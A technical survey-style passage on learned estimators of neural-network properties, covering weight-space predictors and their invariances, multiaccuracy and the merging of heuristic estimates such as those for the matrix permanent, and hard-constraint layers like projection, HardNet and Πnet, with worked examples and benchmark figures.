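### Networks that should receive equal estimates

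Shuffling the weights within a layer changes none of the 56 statistics. A predictor that uses only these statistics therefore gives a trained network and a scrambled copy the same estimate, even though scrambling would reduce the accuracy of most good networks to chance. The predictor does well on the held-out networks because none of them is scrambled.

Unterthiner and colleagues ran such tests on boosted trees that took all 4,970 weights directly as input and had a typical error of about 2 points on CIFAR-10. In 1,000 networks, they shuffled the weights, and separately the biases, within each of the three filter layers. The accuracy estimates moved by 1.3 points on average. They didn't measure the accuracy of the scrambled networks, but any network that had learned something would probably lose far more than that.

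They also tested how rescaling a network's weights affects the estimates. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies all the outputs by the same positive number, so the top-scoring class stays the same for every image. Doubling the weights moved the estimates by 4.0 points on average, and dividing the weights by ten moved them by 11.4. Some of this movement may be correct, because these networks do have biases and roughly half of them use tanh, where rescaling can change the top-scoring class. Still, the training set doesn't pair networks with their doubled copies, so nothing in the training would have taught the predictor to ignore the change.

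Renumbering the filters never changes the function the network computes. Three layers of 16 filters allow (16!)³, or about 10⁴⁰, equivalent arrangements of the same weights, and an estimator that reads the weights as a flat list can return a different estimate for each arrangement.

Later designs prevent this. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) describes a predictor made of *equivariant* layers. If someone renumbers the units of the input network, the output of such a layer is renumbered in the same way and is otherwise unchanged. A further layer sums or averages over every axis along which renumbering is possible, which removes the effect of the numbering, and an ordinary MLP turns the result into an estimate. Renumbering the units therefore leaves the estimate unchanged for every network, including those unlike anything in the training set. *Universal Neural Functionals*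 (2024) extends the construction to other architectures and uses it to predict the success rate of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

Coherence requires more than giving the same estimate when a network's units are renumbered. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) separates targets that depend only on the function a network computes, such as accuracy, from targets that depend on the weights, such as their overall size. An expected output and the probability of a rare output both depend only on the function, so two networks that provably compute the same function should receive equal estimates, even if one has rescaled units or a redundant ReLU. Among the predictors compared in *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026), the ScaleGMN architectures account for both rescaling and renumbering. A redundant ReLU is harder to handle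 because it adds a layer, so no rearrangement or rescaling of the weights turns one network into the other.

That comparison scores each predictor by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the predictor ranks every pair of networks correctly and about 0 if it ranks them at random. A predictor that always returned half the true accuracy would score 1. Linearity and proven bounds concern the size of the estimates, so a high τ is no evidence that a predictor satisfies them.

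### Embeddings, probes and activations

*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes a common two-step method. A model φ compresses the weights θ into a short vector z = φ(θ), called an embedding, and a regression ψ(z) then predicts the property of interest. *WeightCLIP* (2026) also uses information about the dataset to shape the embedding. The predicted property can also be future performance, and *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) describes a method that predicts it for many training runs in order to choose among them. All such predictors are limited by their training data, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) warns that their predictions can be unreliable for other architectures and data distributions.

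Another approach is to run the network on a few chosen inputs, called probes, and base the estimate on its responses. *The Reference Matters* (2026) credits Kahana and colleagues with a 2025 method of this kind, in which training adjusts the probes. An estimate based only on these responses is the same for any two networks that compute the same function, even if one has redundant ReLUs. It is also the same for different functions that agree on the probes, which is a serious weakness if the target is a rare output that no probe triggers. ProbeX, another method from 2025, probes the weight matrix of a single hidden layer instead of the whole network. Two networks that compute the same function can then get different estimates, because their weights in that layer can differ.

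Other predictors use activations on real data. In a 2019 study described by Unterthiner and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues approximated each training example's distance from the boundary between classes at each layer, then used linear regression on these distances to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on training and test data. Unterthiner and colleagues doubt how well this was tested. Jiang and colleagues had trained three networks with each combination of settings, differing only in their random seed, and did not keep the three together when splitting the networks into training and test sets. The gap's variance was about a hundred times smaller among networks with the same settings (10⁻⁵) than among networks in general (10⁻³), so a predictor could have scored well partly by recognising the settings.

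### What minimising squared error guarantees

Let Y be the true value of a quantity for a problem drawn at random from a distribution D, such as the accuracy of a random network from a collection. Let f be an estimate of Y, and let X be any other number that one can compute from the problem. Christiano and colleagues call f *X-accurate* if

E_D[(Y − f)·X] = 0.

The estimator f is *multiaccurate* for a set of predictors if the equation holds for every X in the set, and *self-accurate* if it holds for X = f. When X is the constant 1, the equation requires the errors to average zero. Christiano and colleagues took the term "multiaccuracy" from research on algorithmic fairness, where it describes a model that shows no bias on a given set of statistical tests.

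In one of their examples, an estimator passes some of these tests and fails others. Let Y = 2u + 3v, where u and v are independent standard Gaussians, and let f = 3v. The error is 2u, which averages zero and is uncorrelated with f, so f is 1-accurate and self-accurate. But the average of the error times u is 2, so f is not u-accurate, and adding 2u to f would remove the error.

The connection with training comes from asking how much one can improve f by adding a multiple of X. The mean squared error of f + cX is

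E[(Y − f)²] − 2c·E[(Y − f)X] + c²·E[X²],

which is smallest at c = E[(Y − f)X]/E[X²]. This is zero exactly when f is X-accurate. Christiano and colleagues prove the general version: an estimator is multiaccurate for a set of predictors if and only if adding a linear combination of them cannot reduce its mean squared error. A linear regression already uses the best linear combination of its predictors, so it is multiaccurate for all of them. It is also self-accurate, because its estimate is itself one of those combinations.

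A neural network whose last step is a weighted sum is a linear regression on the units of its final hidden layer. If training continues until no change to the final weights would reduce the squared error, the errors are uncorrelated with each of those units over the training set. A sigmoid at the output changes this condition because it weights each error by the sigmoid's slope. A penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, leaves the errors correlated with each unit in proportion to that unit's weight. For new networks from the same distribution, the correlations are only approximately zero, and the approximation is worse when the training set is small.

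The same adjustment appears in the contest to estimate the expected outputs of random networks. Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, describes two entries that combine analytic calculations with a fitted control variate. A control variate is a quantity with a known average, and subtracting a multiple of its observed deviation from that average can reduce the error of an estimate. The best multiple is again a ratio of the form above. Fitting it to samples from a single network gives a guarantee that holds on average over that network's inputs, while fitting it across many networks gives one that holds on average over networks. The Alignment Research Center scores entries by their mean squared error on networks with random weights, so the contest rewards average accuracy.

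### From averages to single networks

Coherence constraints must hold for each network, whereas multiaccuracy only constrains averages over a distribution D. When the weights vary continuously, any single network has probability zero, so replacing its estimate with an arbitrary value leaves every average unchanged. Christiano and colleagues also object that the choice of D seems arbitrary, since they want an estimate to reflect the arguments about the quantity, regardless of the population it came from. For a learned estimator, D is the population of networks someone chose to train it on.

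An average guarantee can sometimes enforce a constraint on individual networks, but it doesn't always. Suppose that f₁ and f₂ estimate the probabilities of an event and its opposite. Their estimates add up to 1.2 on half of the networks and 0.8 on the other half. Each estimator may be right on average, but the pair is incoherent on every network.

Now let X be the discrepancy f₁ + f₂ − 1. The true probabilities add up to 1, so the errors of the two estimates add up to −X. If both estimates were X-accurate, then

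0 = E[(Y₁ − f₁)X] + E[(Y₂ − f₂)X] = −E[X²],

which is possible only if X is zero on practically every network. Whenever the estimates are incoherent, therefore, adding some multiple of the discrepancy to at least one of them makes it more accurate on average. In this example E[X²] is 0.04, and the mean squared error of one of the estimates can fall by at least 0.01. Violations of linearity always leave room for improvement of this kind.

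Ordinary training does not find the improvement when the two predictors are fitted separately, because nothing makes the errors of one uncorrelated with the output of the other. Linear regression avoids this problem if both fits use the same networks and the same input variables, including a constant. Its coefficients are linear in the values it is fitted to, so for every network the estimate of aX + bY is exactly a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. For example, a classifier's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies on each class, weighted by how common the classes are. Linear regressions for the overall accuracy and for each class would satisfy this relation, but separately fitted boosted trees might not.

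Linear regression also satisfies a version of iterated estimation. In this setting, Christiano and colleagues treat an argument as a program that the estimator runs on the problem, so each argument can supply a predictor. Suppose a small regression uses the predictors from Π′, and a large one uses those from Π, which contains Π′. Fitting a third regression to predict the large regression's estimates from the Π′ predictors gives the small regression again. This happens because the large regression's errors are uncorrelated with the Π′ predictors, so predicting its estimates from them gives the same result as predicting the true values. The equality is exact only if the regressions have no penalty and are fitted to the same networks.

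Ordinary training does not guarantee that an estimator's predictions stay within proven bounds. A plain regression is automatically linear, but it may predict an accuracy below 0 or above 1. Unterthiner and colleagues put a sigmoid at the end of their logit-linear model and neural network, which keeps the predicted accuracy between 0 and 1 but loses the automatic linearity.

### The permanent of a 3 by 3 matrix

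Christiano and colleagues show this conflict with the permanent of a matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row and column gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. A 3 by 3 matrix has six of them. The number of products grows so quickly with the size of the matrix that computing the permanent is infeasible for large matrices, but three simple presumptions of independence give quick estimates.

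The *row-sum estimate* picks one entry from each row and ignores the requirement that they lie in different columns. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the row sums, the average product over all 27 choices is r₁r₂r₃/27. Multiplying by the six products in the permanent gives

R = (2/9)·r₁r₂r₃.

The *column-sum estimate* does the same with the column sums:

C = (2/9)·c₁c₂c₃.

The *matrix-sum estimate* ignores both requirements and picks three entries from anywhere in the matrix, with repetition allowed. If s is the sum of all nine entries, then

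M = (6/729)·s³ = (2/243)·s³.

To merge the three by regression, one needs a distribution. Christiano and colleagues draw every entry independently from a standard Gaussian. Let P be the true permanent. The averages of R², C², PR and PC are then all 4/3. The averages of RC, RM, CM and PM are all 8/27, and the average of M² is 20/27. All four quantities have mean zero, so the regression needs no constant. By symmetry, the best merge has the form a(R + C) + bM, and its error must be uncorrelated with R and with M:

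(4/3 + 8/27)·a + (8/27)·b = 4/3,

(16/27)·a + (20/27)·b = 8/27.

These simplify to 11a + 2b = 9 and 4a + 5b = 2, so the merged estimate is

(41/47)·(R + C) − (14/47)·M.

The coefficient of M is negative because R and C both contain some of the information in M, so adding them counts it twice. Over Gaussian matrices, R alone explains 22 per cent of the variance of the permanent, the best combination of R and C explains 36 per cent, and the full merge, which is the best linear combination of all three, explains 37 per cent.

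The matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros has permanent 0, because every product includes a zero. At least one row sum and one column sum are zero, so R = C = 0. But s = 1, so M = 2/243, and the merged estimate is −(14/47)·(2/243), or about −0.0025. A one-line proof shows that a matrix without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent, so the best linear merge violates respect for proofs.

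A simple form of projection replaces negative estimates with zero whenever the matrix has no negative entries. This reduces the mean squared error, because the true value is never negative for such matrices. But it also raises the average estimate, so the errors no longer average zero and multiaccuracy fails. Christiano and colleagues consider a cruder repair, which returns a fixed constant for all nonnegative matrices and a regression for the others. With suitable coefficients it might satisfy every condition, but they reject it because it discards all three estimates in the case of interest.

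They find a more natural merge for nonnegative matrices by multiplying:

R·C/M.

This starts from M, multiplies it by R/M to correct for the requirement of different rows, and multiplies again by C/M to correct for the requirement of different columns. The result is never negative if the entries are not. It can be far better than the regression on individual matrices, but not always:

| Matrix (3 by 3) | Permanent | Regression merge | Multiplicative merge |
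|---|---|---|---|
| A single 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | −0.0025 | 0 |
| All entries 1 | 6 | 8.68 | 6 |
| 1 on the diagonal, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The regression merge is optimal on average but overshoots by 45 per cent on the matrix of ones. Only one Gaussian matrix in 512 has no negative entries, so such matrices hardly affect the coefficients.

The multiplicative merge has no comparable guarantee on average. For Gaussian matrices, s can be arbitrarily close to zero while R and C are not, which makes the quotient so large that its average does not exist. The merge also gets the average wrong for matrices of zeros and ones. Across the 16 such 2 by 2 matrices, the permanent averages 0.5, but the merge averages about 0.41 (counting 0/0 as 0). Christiano and colleagues suggest replacing M with an estimate that never picks the same entry twice, which raises the merge's average here to about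 0.47. They know of no natural estimator that is multiaccurate for R, C and M and also nonnegative on every nonnegative matrix.

### The cost of an exact merge

Merging the three estimates of the permanent required the average of each product, such as RC. A formula gives these averages for Gaussian matrices, but in other problems computing them can be infeasible.

Christiano and colleagues show this for the average product of n Gaussian variables with mean zero, a calculation that arises when estimating the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies. The answer is a sum over all the ways to divide the variables into pairs. For four variables with covariances Σᵢⱼ, it is

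Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃.

For 20 variables there are 654,729,075 terms. Summing over only some of the pairings gives an estimate that takes less computation. For example, splitting the 20 variables into five blocks of four and pairing them only within blocks covers 3⁵ = 243 pairings. Computing this requires only five sums of three terms each, multiplied together.

Suppose two partial sums cover ten pairings each and share m of them. If the covariances are independent standard Gaussians, the best linear merge multiplies each partial sum by 10/(10 + m) and adds the results. With no overlap, the multiplier is 1 and the merge is a plain sum. As m approaches ten, the multiplier approaches ½ and the merge approaches an average. An exactly accurate merge therefore requires knowing m.

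Partial sums with short descriptions can cover exponentially many pairings, and Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the pairings that two such sums share is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for that. The proof turns a logical formula into two partial sums whose shared pairings match the ways to satisfy the formula one to one. The theorem covers only exact, linear merges, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no fast algorithm can produce any exactly accurate merge of such estimates, linear or not.

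A learned estimator avoids the counting by estimating correlations from examples, but it can need exponentially many of them. Let X be the product of 20 independent standard Gaussians. The average of X² is 1, but its variance is 3²⁰ − 1, or about 3.5 billion. Nearly all of the average comes from rare, enormous products that a training set of ordinary size would not contain. A regression fitted to that set would be multiaccurate on its own examples but could be far from multiaccurate over the whole distribution.

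Christiano and colleagues therefore require only approximate accuracy, which allows a small correlation between the errors and each predictor. Their algorithm draws random pairings from one partial sum, checks what fraction also belong to the other, and runs the regression with these estimated overlaps. With high probability, the result is approximately multiaccurate and approximately self-accurate. The running time is polynomial in the size of the descriptions, the required precision, and 1/σ, where σ measures how far the partial sums are from being redundant. For two partial sums with correlation 0.99, σ is 0.01, and the bound on the number of samples contains a factor of 1/σ⁴, or 100 million. If two partial sums cover exponentially many pairings and differ in only one, the algorithm takes exponential time.

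Ridge regression should remove the dependence on σ, because its penalty prevents the huge coefficients that nearly redundant predictors can produce. Christiano and colleagues believe the merge would then stay approximately accurate for each partial sum but might lose self-accuracy, in which case multiplying all its estimates by some constant would improve them.

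## Building constraints into the architecture or the output

An estimator trained only on squared error can violate linearity or a proven bound on any given network. *Hard enforcement* prevents this, either by using an architecture whose estimates are coherent for all parameter values or by correcting the estimates before use. Unlike a penalty in the training loss, which only discourages violations, it rules them out on every network, however different from those in the training set.

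### Averages over predicted points

To make an estimator linear, one can train it to predict a distribution and compute every estimate from that. Suppose each quantity is the average of some function g over the network's inputs. For the expected output, g(x) is the output itself, and for the probability of an event, g(x) is 1 if the event occurs on input x and 0 otherwise. Given the network's weights, the model chooses m input points x₁, …, x_m and gives each a nonnegative share s₁, …, s_m, with the shares adding up to one. Its estimate of the average of g is

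s₁·g(x₁) + s₂·g(x₂) + … + s_m·g(x_m).

The shares can come from a softmax, which exponentiates the model's raw outputs and divides each result by the sum of the results. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) lists softmax, sigmoid (for upper and lower bounds) and ReLU (for nonnegativity) among the standard components that already enforce a hard constraint.

These estimates are coherent for the same reason that Monte Carlo estimates computed from the same inputs are. Sampling is the special case in which the points are random and equally weighted, so training only has to find better points and weights.

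The drawback is that any small set of weighted points gives the wrong average for some function. For a single standard Gaussian input z, placing weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 at −√3, 0 and √3 gives the exact averages of z, z² and z⁴, which are 0, 1 and 3. But it gives 0.289 for the average of relu(z), when the true value is 0.399. Raising the two outer weights to 0.230 corrects the relu average but changes the estimate for z² to 1.38. Moving the outer points to ±1.253 and giving each a weight of 0.318 corrects the averages of both relu(z) and z², but the estimate for z⁴ is then 1.57 instead of 3.

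The loss can be zero for a limited list of questions. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, shows that weights on at most k + 1 possible worlds can reproduce any k coherent probabilities of logical formulas. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem in geometry, which applies equally to averages. A model that answers 100 questions about a network therefore needs at most 101 points, provided it can choose new points for each network, but training is not guaranteed to find them.

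Rare outputs are hard to estimate this way because the estimate is exactly zero if none of the points triggers the event. To return 10⁻⁹, the model must find an input that triggers the event and give it a share of 10⁻⁹, and finding the input may be harder than estimating the probability. A model can avoid this search by predicting a distribution over outputs directly, for example with a softmax over the vocabulary. It then returns about 10⁻⁹ for a token whose raw score is 20.7 below that of a dominant alternative. Estimates computed from this distribution alone are coherent with each other, but they aren't constrained to agree with estimates of quantities defined elsewhere in the network, such as the average activation of a hidden unit. A joint distribution would impose that constraint, but for 30 yes-or-no properties it has over a billion entries.

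Iterated estimation can also hold by construction for a narrow class of arguments. A model can list many complete sets of answers in advance and assign each a probability. An argument may only eliminate the sets it refutes, and the model then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. This is ordinary conditioning, so the present estimate is always the average of the possible later ones. For the sum of twenty digits, such a model returns 90, then 90.5 once a proof shows that the first digit is 5. However, a heuristic argument that refutes none of the sets cannot change the model's estimates.

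### Clipping to proven bounds

The estimate of 1.38 for the mean of z² contradicts the proof that this mean is 1. The most direct remedy for such violations is *clipping*, which moves any estimate outside its proven bounds to the nearer bound.

For neural networks, the bounds can come from a *verifier*, a program that proves statements about a network's output for every input in some region. *Interval bound propagation*, one of the least compute-intensive methods, starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input and computes limits for every unit, layer by layer. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper limit of its input and each negative weight by the lower limit of its input, then adds the results. It then applies ReLU to both limits.

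Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1 and the network adds relu(x) to relu(−x). Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the sum between 0 and 2. The sum is actually |x|, which never exceeds 1. The bound is valid but loose because the method ignores that the two units are never positive together. Cutting the range of x into pieces tightens the bound. If x is uniformly distributed, twenty equal pieces are enough to place the average of |x| between 0.45 and 0.55. But for a network with 256 inputs, cutting each range just once produces 2²⁵⁶ boxes. Min and Azizan describe the same trade-off among verifiers generally. Methods that solve the constraints exactly can often settle any question, but they have not scaled to practical networks. Approximate methods never prove anything false, but they often fail to prove statements that are true.

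Gaussian inputs raise a further problem because they have no upper or lower limit. To bound the probability of an event, one can verify the network on a large box of inputs and add the probability that an input falls outside it. With 256 independent inputs, the chance that any of them falls outside the range from −6 to 6 is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. If a verifier proves that the event never happens inside the box, its probability is at most that number. This is a useful bound on the probability of a catastrophe, but it is too loose to show whether that probability is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹².

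Clipping always improves a single estimate that lies outside its bounds, as with the negative estimates of the permanent, but it makes poor use of the proof of those bounds. Christiano and colleagues consider the seventh decimal digit of √101, which is estimated at 4.5 without any argument. A short calculation proves that the digit is 5, 6, 7 or 8. They want the estimate to move to 6.5, the average of those four digits, but clipping moves it only to 5. If the four digits are equally likely, the expected squared error is 5.25 for the original estimate, 3.5 after clipping and 1.25 for an estimate of 6.5.

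Clipping an estimate to a proven bound can also make it inconsistent with other estimates. Suppose an estimator returns 1.2 for X, 0.3 for Y and 1.5 for X + Y, which satisfies linearity. If a verifier then proves that X is at most 1, clipping lowers the estimate of X to 1. The estimates for X and Y now add up to 1.3, but the estimate for X + Y is still 1.5, so linearity no longer holds.

One could discard the 1.5 and compute the total from its parts. DC3, a method Donti and colleagues published in 2021, similarly handles equations by having the model predict some of the numbers and solving for the rest. Min and Azizan point out that a fixed choice of which numbers to predict can fail. In the equation x·f₁ + (x − 1)·f₂ = 1, f₂ must be −1 when x is 0, and f₁ must be 1 when x is 1, so neither can be predicted freely for every x. Discarding the 1.5 also loses information, since it may have been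 the best of the three estimates.

### Projection and the dominance theorem

Projection adjusts all the estimates at once. Let p₁, …, p_n be the estimates and let C be the set of all lists of n numbers that satisfy the chosen constraints. The projection is the list q in C that minimises

(q₁ − p₁)² + (q₂ − p₂)² + … + (q_n − p_n)².

In the example, C requires the third number to be the sum of the first two and the first to be at most 1. The nearest such list to (1.2, 0.3, 1.5) is (1, 0.4, 1.4). The estimate of Y rises, although no bound applies to it directly, because X is capped at 1 and the original estimate of X + Y is higher than 1 + 0.3.

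Linear constraints make C convex, so every list t in C satisfies

|t − q|² ≤ |t − p|² − |q − p|²,

where |t − q|² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The true values satisfy every valid constraint, so they are one such t. Projection therefore lowers the total squared error by at least the squared distance it moves the estimates, which here is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. The guarantee covers only the total. If the true values are 1, 0.3 and 1.3, the total error falls from 0.08 to 0.02, but the estimate of Y was exactly right before and is now off by 0.1.

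For probabilities, this inequality leads to the statistician Bruno de Finetti's classic argument for coherence. He scored forecasts by their squared distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) extended his argument to every continuous *proper* scoring rule, meaning any penalty that people expect to minimise by stating the probability they believe. Squared error is proper, but absolute error is not, because someone who believes 0.6 can lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47 by announcing 0.65.

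They proved that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a strictly lower penalty in every possible outcome. They also proved that no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome. The proof uses de Finetti's description of the coherent forecasts: if each possible outcome is written as a list of zeros and ones, the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these lists. These averages form a convex set, and projecting an incoherent forecast onto it gives the better forecast.

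Return to the estimator that gives probability 0.6 both to an event and to its opposite. One of the two occurs, so the squared loss is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

The projection gives 0.5 and 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 whichever event occurs. This projection removes the arbitrage and is guaranteed to lower the loss, even though nobody has looked at the network.

The theorem is about outcomes, but here we are estimating a probability. The inequality still applies because the true probabilities are coherent and so belong to the convex set, and it holds for every member of that set. The squared error of the pair falls by 0.02 whatever the event's true probability is. It falls from 0.10 to 0.08 if that probability is 0.3, and from 0.52 to 0.50 if it is 10⁻⁹.

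Projection helps more when there are more constraints per estimate. If n estimates have independent errors of equal size, projecting onto a single equation removes 1/n of the expected squared error. That is half for an event and its opposite, but only 1/50,000 for the probabilities of 50,000 tokens, which must add up to one. Projection does not reduce errors that leave the equation satisfied, such as overestimating an event and underestimating its opposite by the same amount.

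Inequalities can bring larger gains. Suppose that an estimator gives probability 0.95 to an output above 5 and 0.55 to an output above 3. This is incoherent, because every output above 5 is also above 3. The projection is 0.75 for both. These are the penalties in the three possible cases:

| Outcome | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| Between 3 and 5 | 1.105 | 0.625 |
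| Below 3 | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The penalty falls by at least 0.08, and by 0.48 if the output lies between the two thresholds.

For rare outputs, the choice of penalty matters more than the theorem suggests. Suppose the two estimated probabilities are 10⁻⁶ for an output above 5 and 10⁻⁹ for one above 3. Under squared error, the projection replaces both with their ordinary average, about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the guaranteed gain is about 5 × 10⁻¹³. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Projection under this score roughly averages the logarithms of the estimates, which gives about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Both answers are coherent and each beats the original estimates under its own penalty, but they differ by a factor of about 16.

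Later work removed most of the theorem's technical conditions. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, weakened the continuity requirement as far as possible. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, show that for a broad class of scoring rules for forecasts of averages, forecasts are coherent in the betting sense exactly when no rival beats them by a fixed margin in every case. The weak point for a learned estimator is that the guarantee requires every constraint to be true, so a single mistaken "proof" can push the estimates away from the right answer.

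### Projection inside the network

The guarantee applies to projection after training. Many designers instead make projection the model's last layer and train through it, so the training loss measures the corrected estimates. Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, warn that adding the layer only after training can make the results worse than necessary. Training through the layer requires its derivatives to compute updates for the rest of the model.

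Πnet handles any convex set, including the ones needed here, which are defined by linear equations, upper and lower bounds, or the requirement that a list of probabilities add up to one. It splits the constraints into two groups that are easy to satisfy separately, typically with the equations in one and the bounds in the other. The Douglas–Rachford algorithm then alternates between the groups until it converges to the nearest point that satisfies both. To compute derivatives, Πnet uses the fact that another iteration would leave the solution unchanged. Differentiating this condition gives a linear system to solve, so Πnet doesn't need to store every iteration.

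In practice the procedure stops after a fixed number of iterations, so the result may slightly violate the bounds, although it satisfies the equations exactly. Grontas and colleagues count a violation of up to 0.001 as acceptable in their tests and see little benefit in going below 0.00001. An estimator of rare outputs needs far more precision, since a probability of −0.00001 would pass. If the remaining violations were clipped, the result would no longer satisfy the equations.

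HardNet avoids iteration with a formula. Let f be the list of raw estimates, let A be the matrix whose rows are the constraints, and let l and u be the lower and upper limits on Af. The corrected list is

f + A⁺·[relu(l − Af) − relu(Af − u)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

The bracket measures how much the estimates violate each constraint, and A⁺ converts these violations into corrections to the estimates. The formula requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so there can't be more rows than estimates. Min and Azizan prove that if ordinary networks can approximate every function in some class, networks with this layer can approximate every function in that class that satisfies the constraints.

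Unlike projection, HardNet does not always return the nearest coherent list, so it loses the guarantee about error. It leaves the value of every satisfied constraint unchanged. In the earlier example, the estimated probability is 0.95 for an output above 5 and 0.55 for an output above 3. Suppose HardNet must keep the first probability between 0 and 1 and no larger than the second. The first constraint already holds, so HardNet keeps the 0.95 and raises the 0.55 to 0.95. If the output turns out to be below 3, this increases the squared loss from 1.205 to 1.805. Without the first constraint, HardNet returns 0.75 for both, the same as projection. Training through the layer can teach a model to compensate on familiar networks, but on an unfamiliar one the correction may make the estimates worse.

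Nearest-point projection can remove the gradient that training needs. If a proof caps an estimate at 1, raw outputs of 1.2 and 5 both become 1, and a slight change to either has no effect on the result. The derivative is zero, so training gets no signal about which way to move the raw output. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, identify this as a general problem, since projection sends whole regions of raw outputs to the same face of the permitted set. Their alternative picks an anchor point inside the set and smoothly shrinks the distance from it, so that different raw outputs always give different results strictly inside the bounds. They report strong results with little computation, especially in choosing investment portfolios. However, the layer has to move some estimates that were already coherent to make room for those it brings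 in from outside, so its output isn't guaranteed to be closer to the truth than its input.

### Measured violations, accuracy and cost

The experiments with these layers cover curve fitting, optimisation, control and synthetic data. They show what hard enforcement does to a learned model, but none involves estimating a neural network quantity.

In Min and Azizan's simplest test, networks learn a function from −2 to 2 that must avoid certain regions. They trained on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and compared HardNet with a plain network, a network trained with a penalty on violations, and DC3, which completes the equations and then takes gradient steps to reduce violations of the inequalities.

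| Method | Mean squared error | Largest violation | Average violation | Test time (ms) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 2.2 |
| Penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 3.9 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 0.43 | 6.02 | 15.7 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 5.6 |

HardNet's error is less than a tenth of the plain network's. Part of the test range lies beyond the training points, where there are no data to guide the estimates but the constraints rule out large errors. This is encouraging for estimates on unfamiliar networks, but only where the constraints are as informative as these. A constraint that two probabilities add up to one, for example, is less informative because it doesn't indicate how large either one is.

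In the second test, unlike the first, the model is trained directly on the function to be minimised, and the constraints limit how low it can go. The model must choose 100 numbers that minimise the function subject to 50 equations and 50 inequalities. A conventional optimiser reaches −14.28 on average in 1,182 milliseconds. HardNet reaches −14.10 in 6.7 milliseconds without violating any constraints, and DC3 reaches −12.57. The plain network reaches −27.43, but only because it ignores the constraints. HardNet took about 22 minutes to train, and the plain network took little more than one. In a third test, which involved steering a vehicle around two obstacles, HardNet's routes were safe, but their objective value (lower is better) was 8 per cent higher than that of the network trained with a penalty, which broke the safety constraints.

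Grontas and colleagues tested methods on the same kind of optimisation problem at two sizes, the larger with 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. They counted a problem as solved if no constraint was violated by more than 0.001 and the objective was within 5 per cent of the best. Πnet solved the vast majority of the test problems after 50 passes through the training data. DC3 did much worse after 1,000 passes. It failed to train on the large problems with its default settings, and after retuning its violations were still too large to be useful. A general-purpose projection layer, built with the JAXopt software library, needed about 14 hours of training on the large problems. The training time for exact projection therefore depends heavily on the implementation.

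Synthetic data provide the clearest record of how often unconstrained models break obvious rules. In *Beyond the convexity assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) trained five kinds of generative model to produce synthetic tables resembling five real datasets. The rules were simple facts about the data, for example that the highest recorded haemoglobin level is at least as high as the lowest. Depending on the model and dataset, between 7 and 100 per cent of the generated rows broke at least one rule, and in 13 of the 25 combinations more than half did.

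Their remedy, the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, goes through the columns in a fixed order and moves each value to the nearest one that the rules allow, given the columns already settled. This eliminated violations. To measure quality, they trained classifiers on the artificial rows and tested them on real data. On the four classification datasets, the layer improved the F1 score (which combines a classifier's false alarms and misses) in 19 of 20 cases, by up to 21 percentage points. Discarding the rows that broke a rule lowered the score in 17 of the 20. Generating 1,000 rows took 0.05 to 0.15 seconds without the layer and 0.10 to 0.22 seconds with it.

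Stoian and Giunchiglia also compared their layer with an earlier one that enforces only rules expressible as plain linear inequalities. The advantage here was smaller: their layer had a better F1 score in 13 of 20 cases, and two other measures showed no statistically significant difference. Much of the benefit apparently came from the simpler rules, which suggests that enforcing only some of the constraints can still help. This may not carry over to estimators, because generating a realistic table is a different goal from making an accurate estimate.

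### Constraints that are not convex

The refinement layer permits rules containing "or", so the allowed values can form separate regions, and projection is then no longer guaranteed to reduce error. Suppose a quantity is known to be either 0 or 1, and the estimate is 0.6. Projection moves the estimate to 1, the nearest allowed value. If the true value is 0, the squared error rises from 0.36 to 1. When either value is possible, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error lies between them, so moving it to 0 or 1 increases the error on average.

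The presumption of independence sets one estimate equal to the product of two others, so the estimates that satisfy it form a curved set rather than a broken one. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) enforces nonlinear equations and inequalities like this one iteratively. At each step, it replaces the constraints with linear approximations near the current estimates, then moves the estimates part of the way towards satisfying those approximations.

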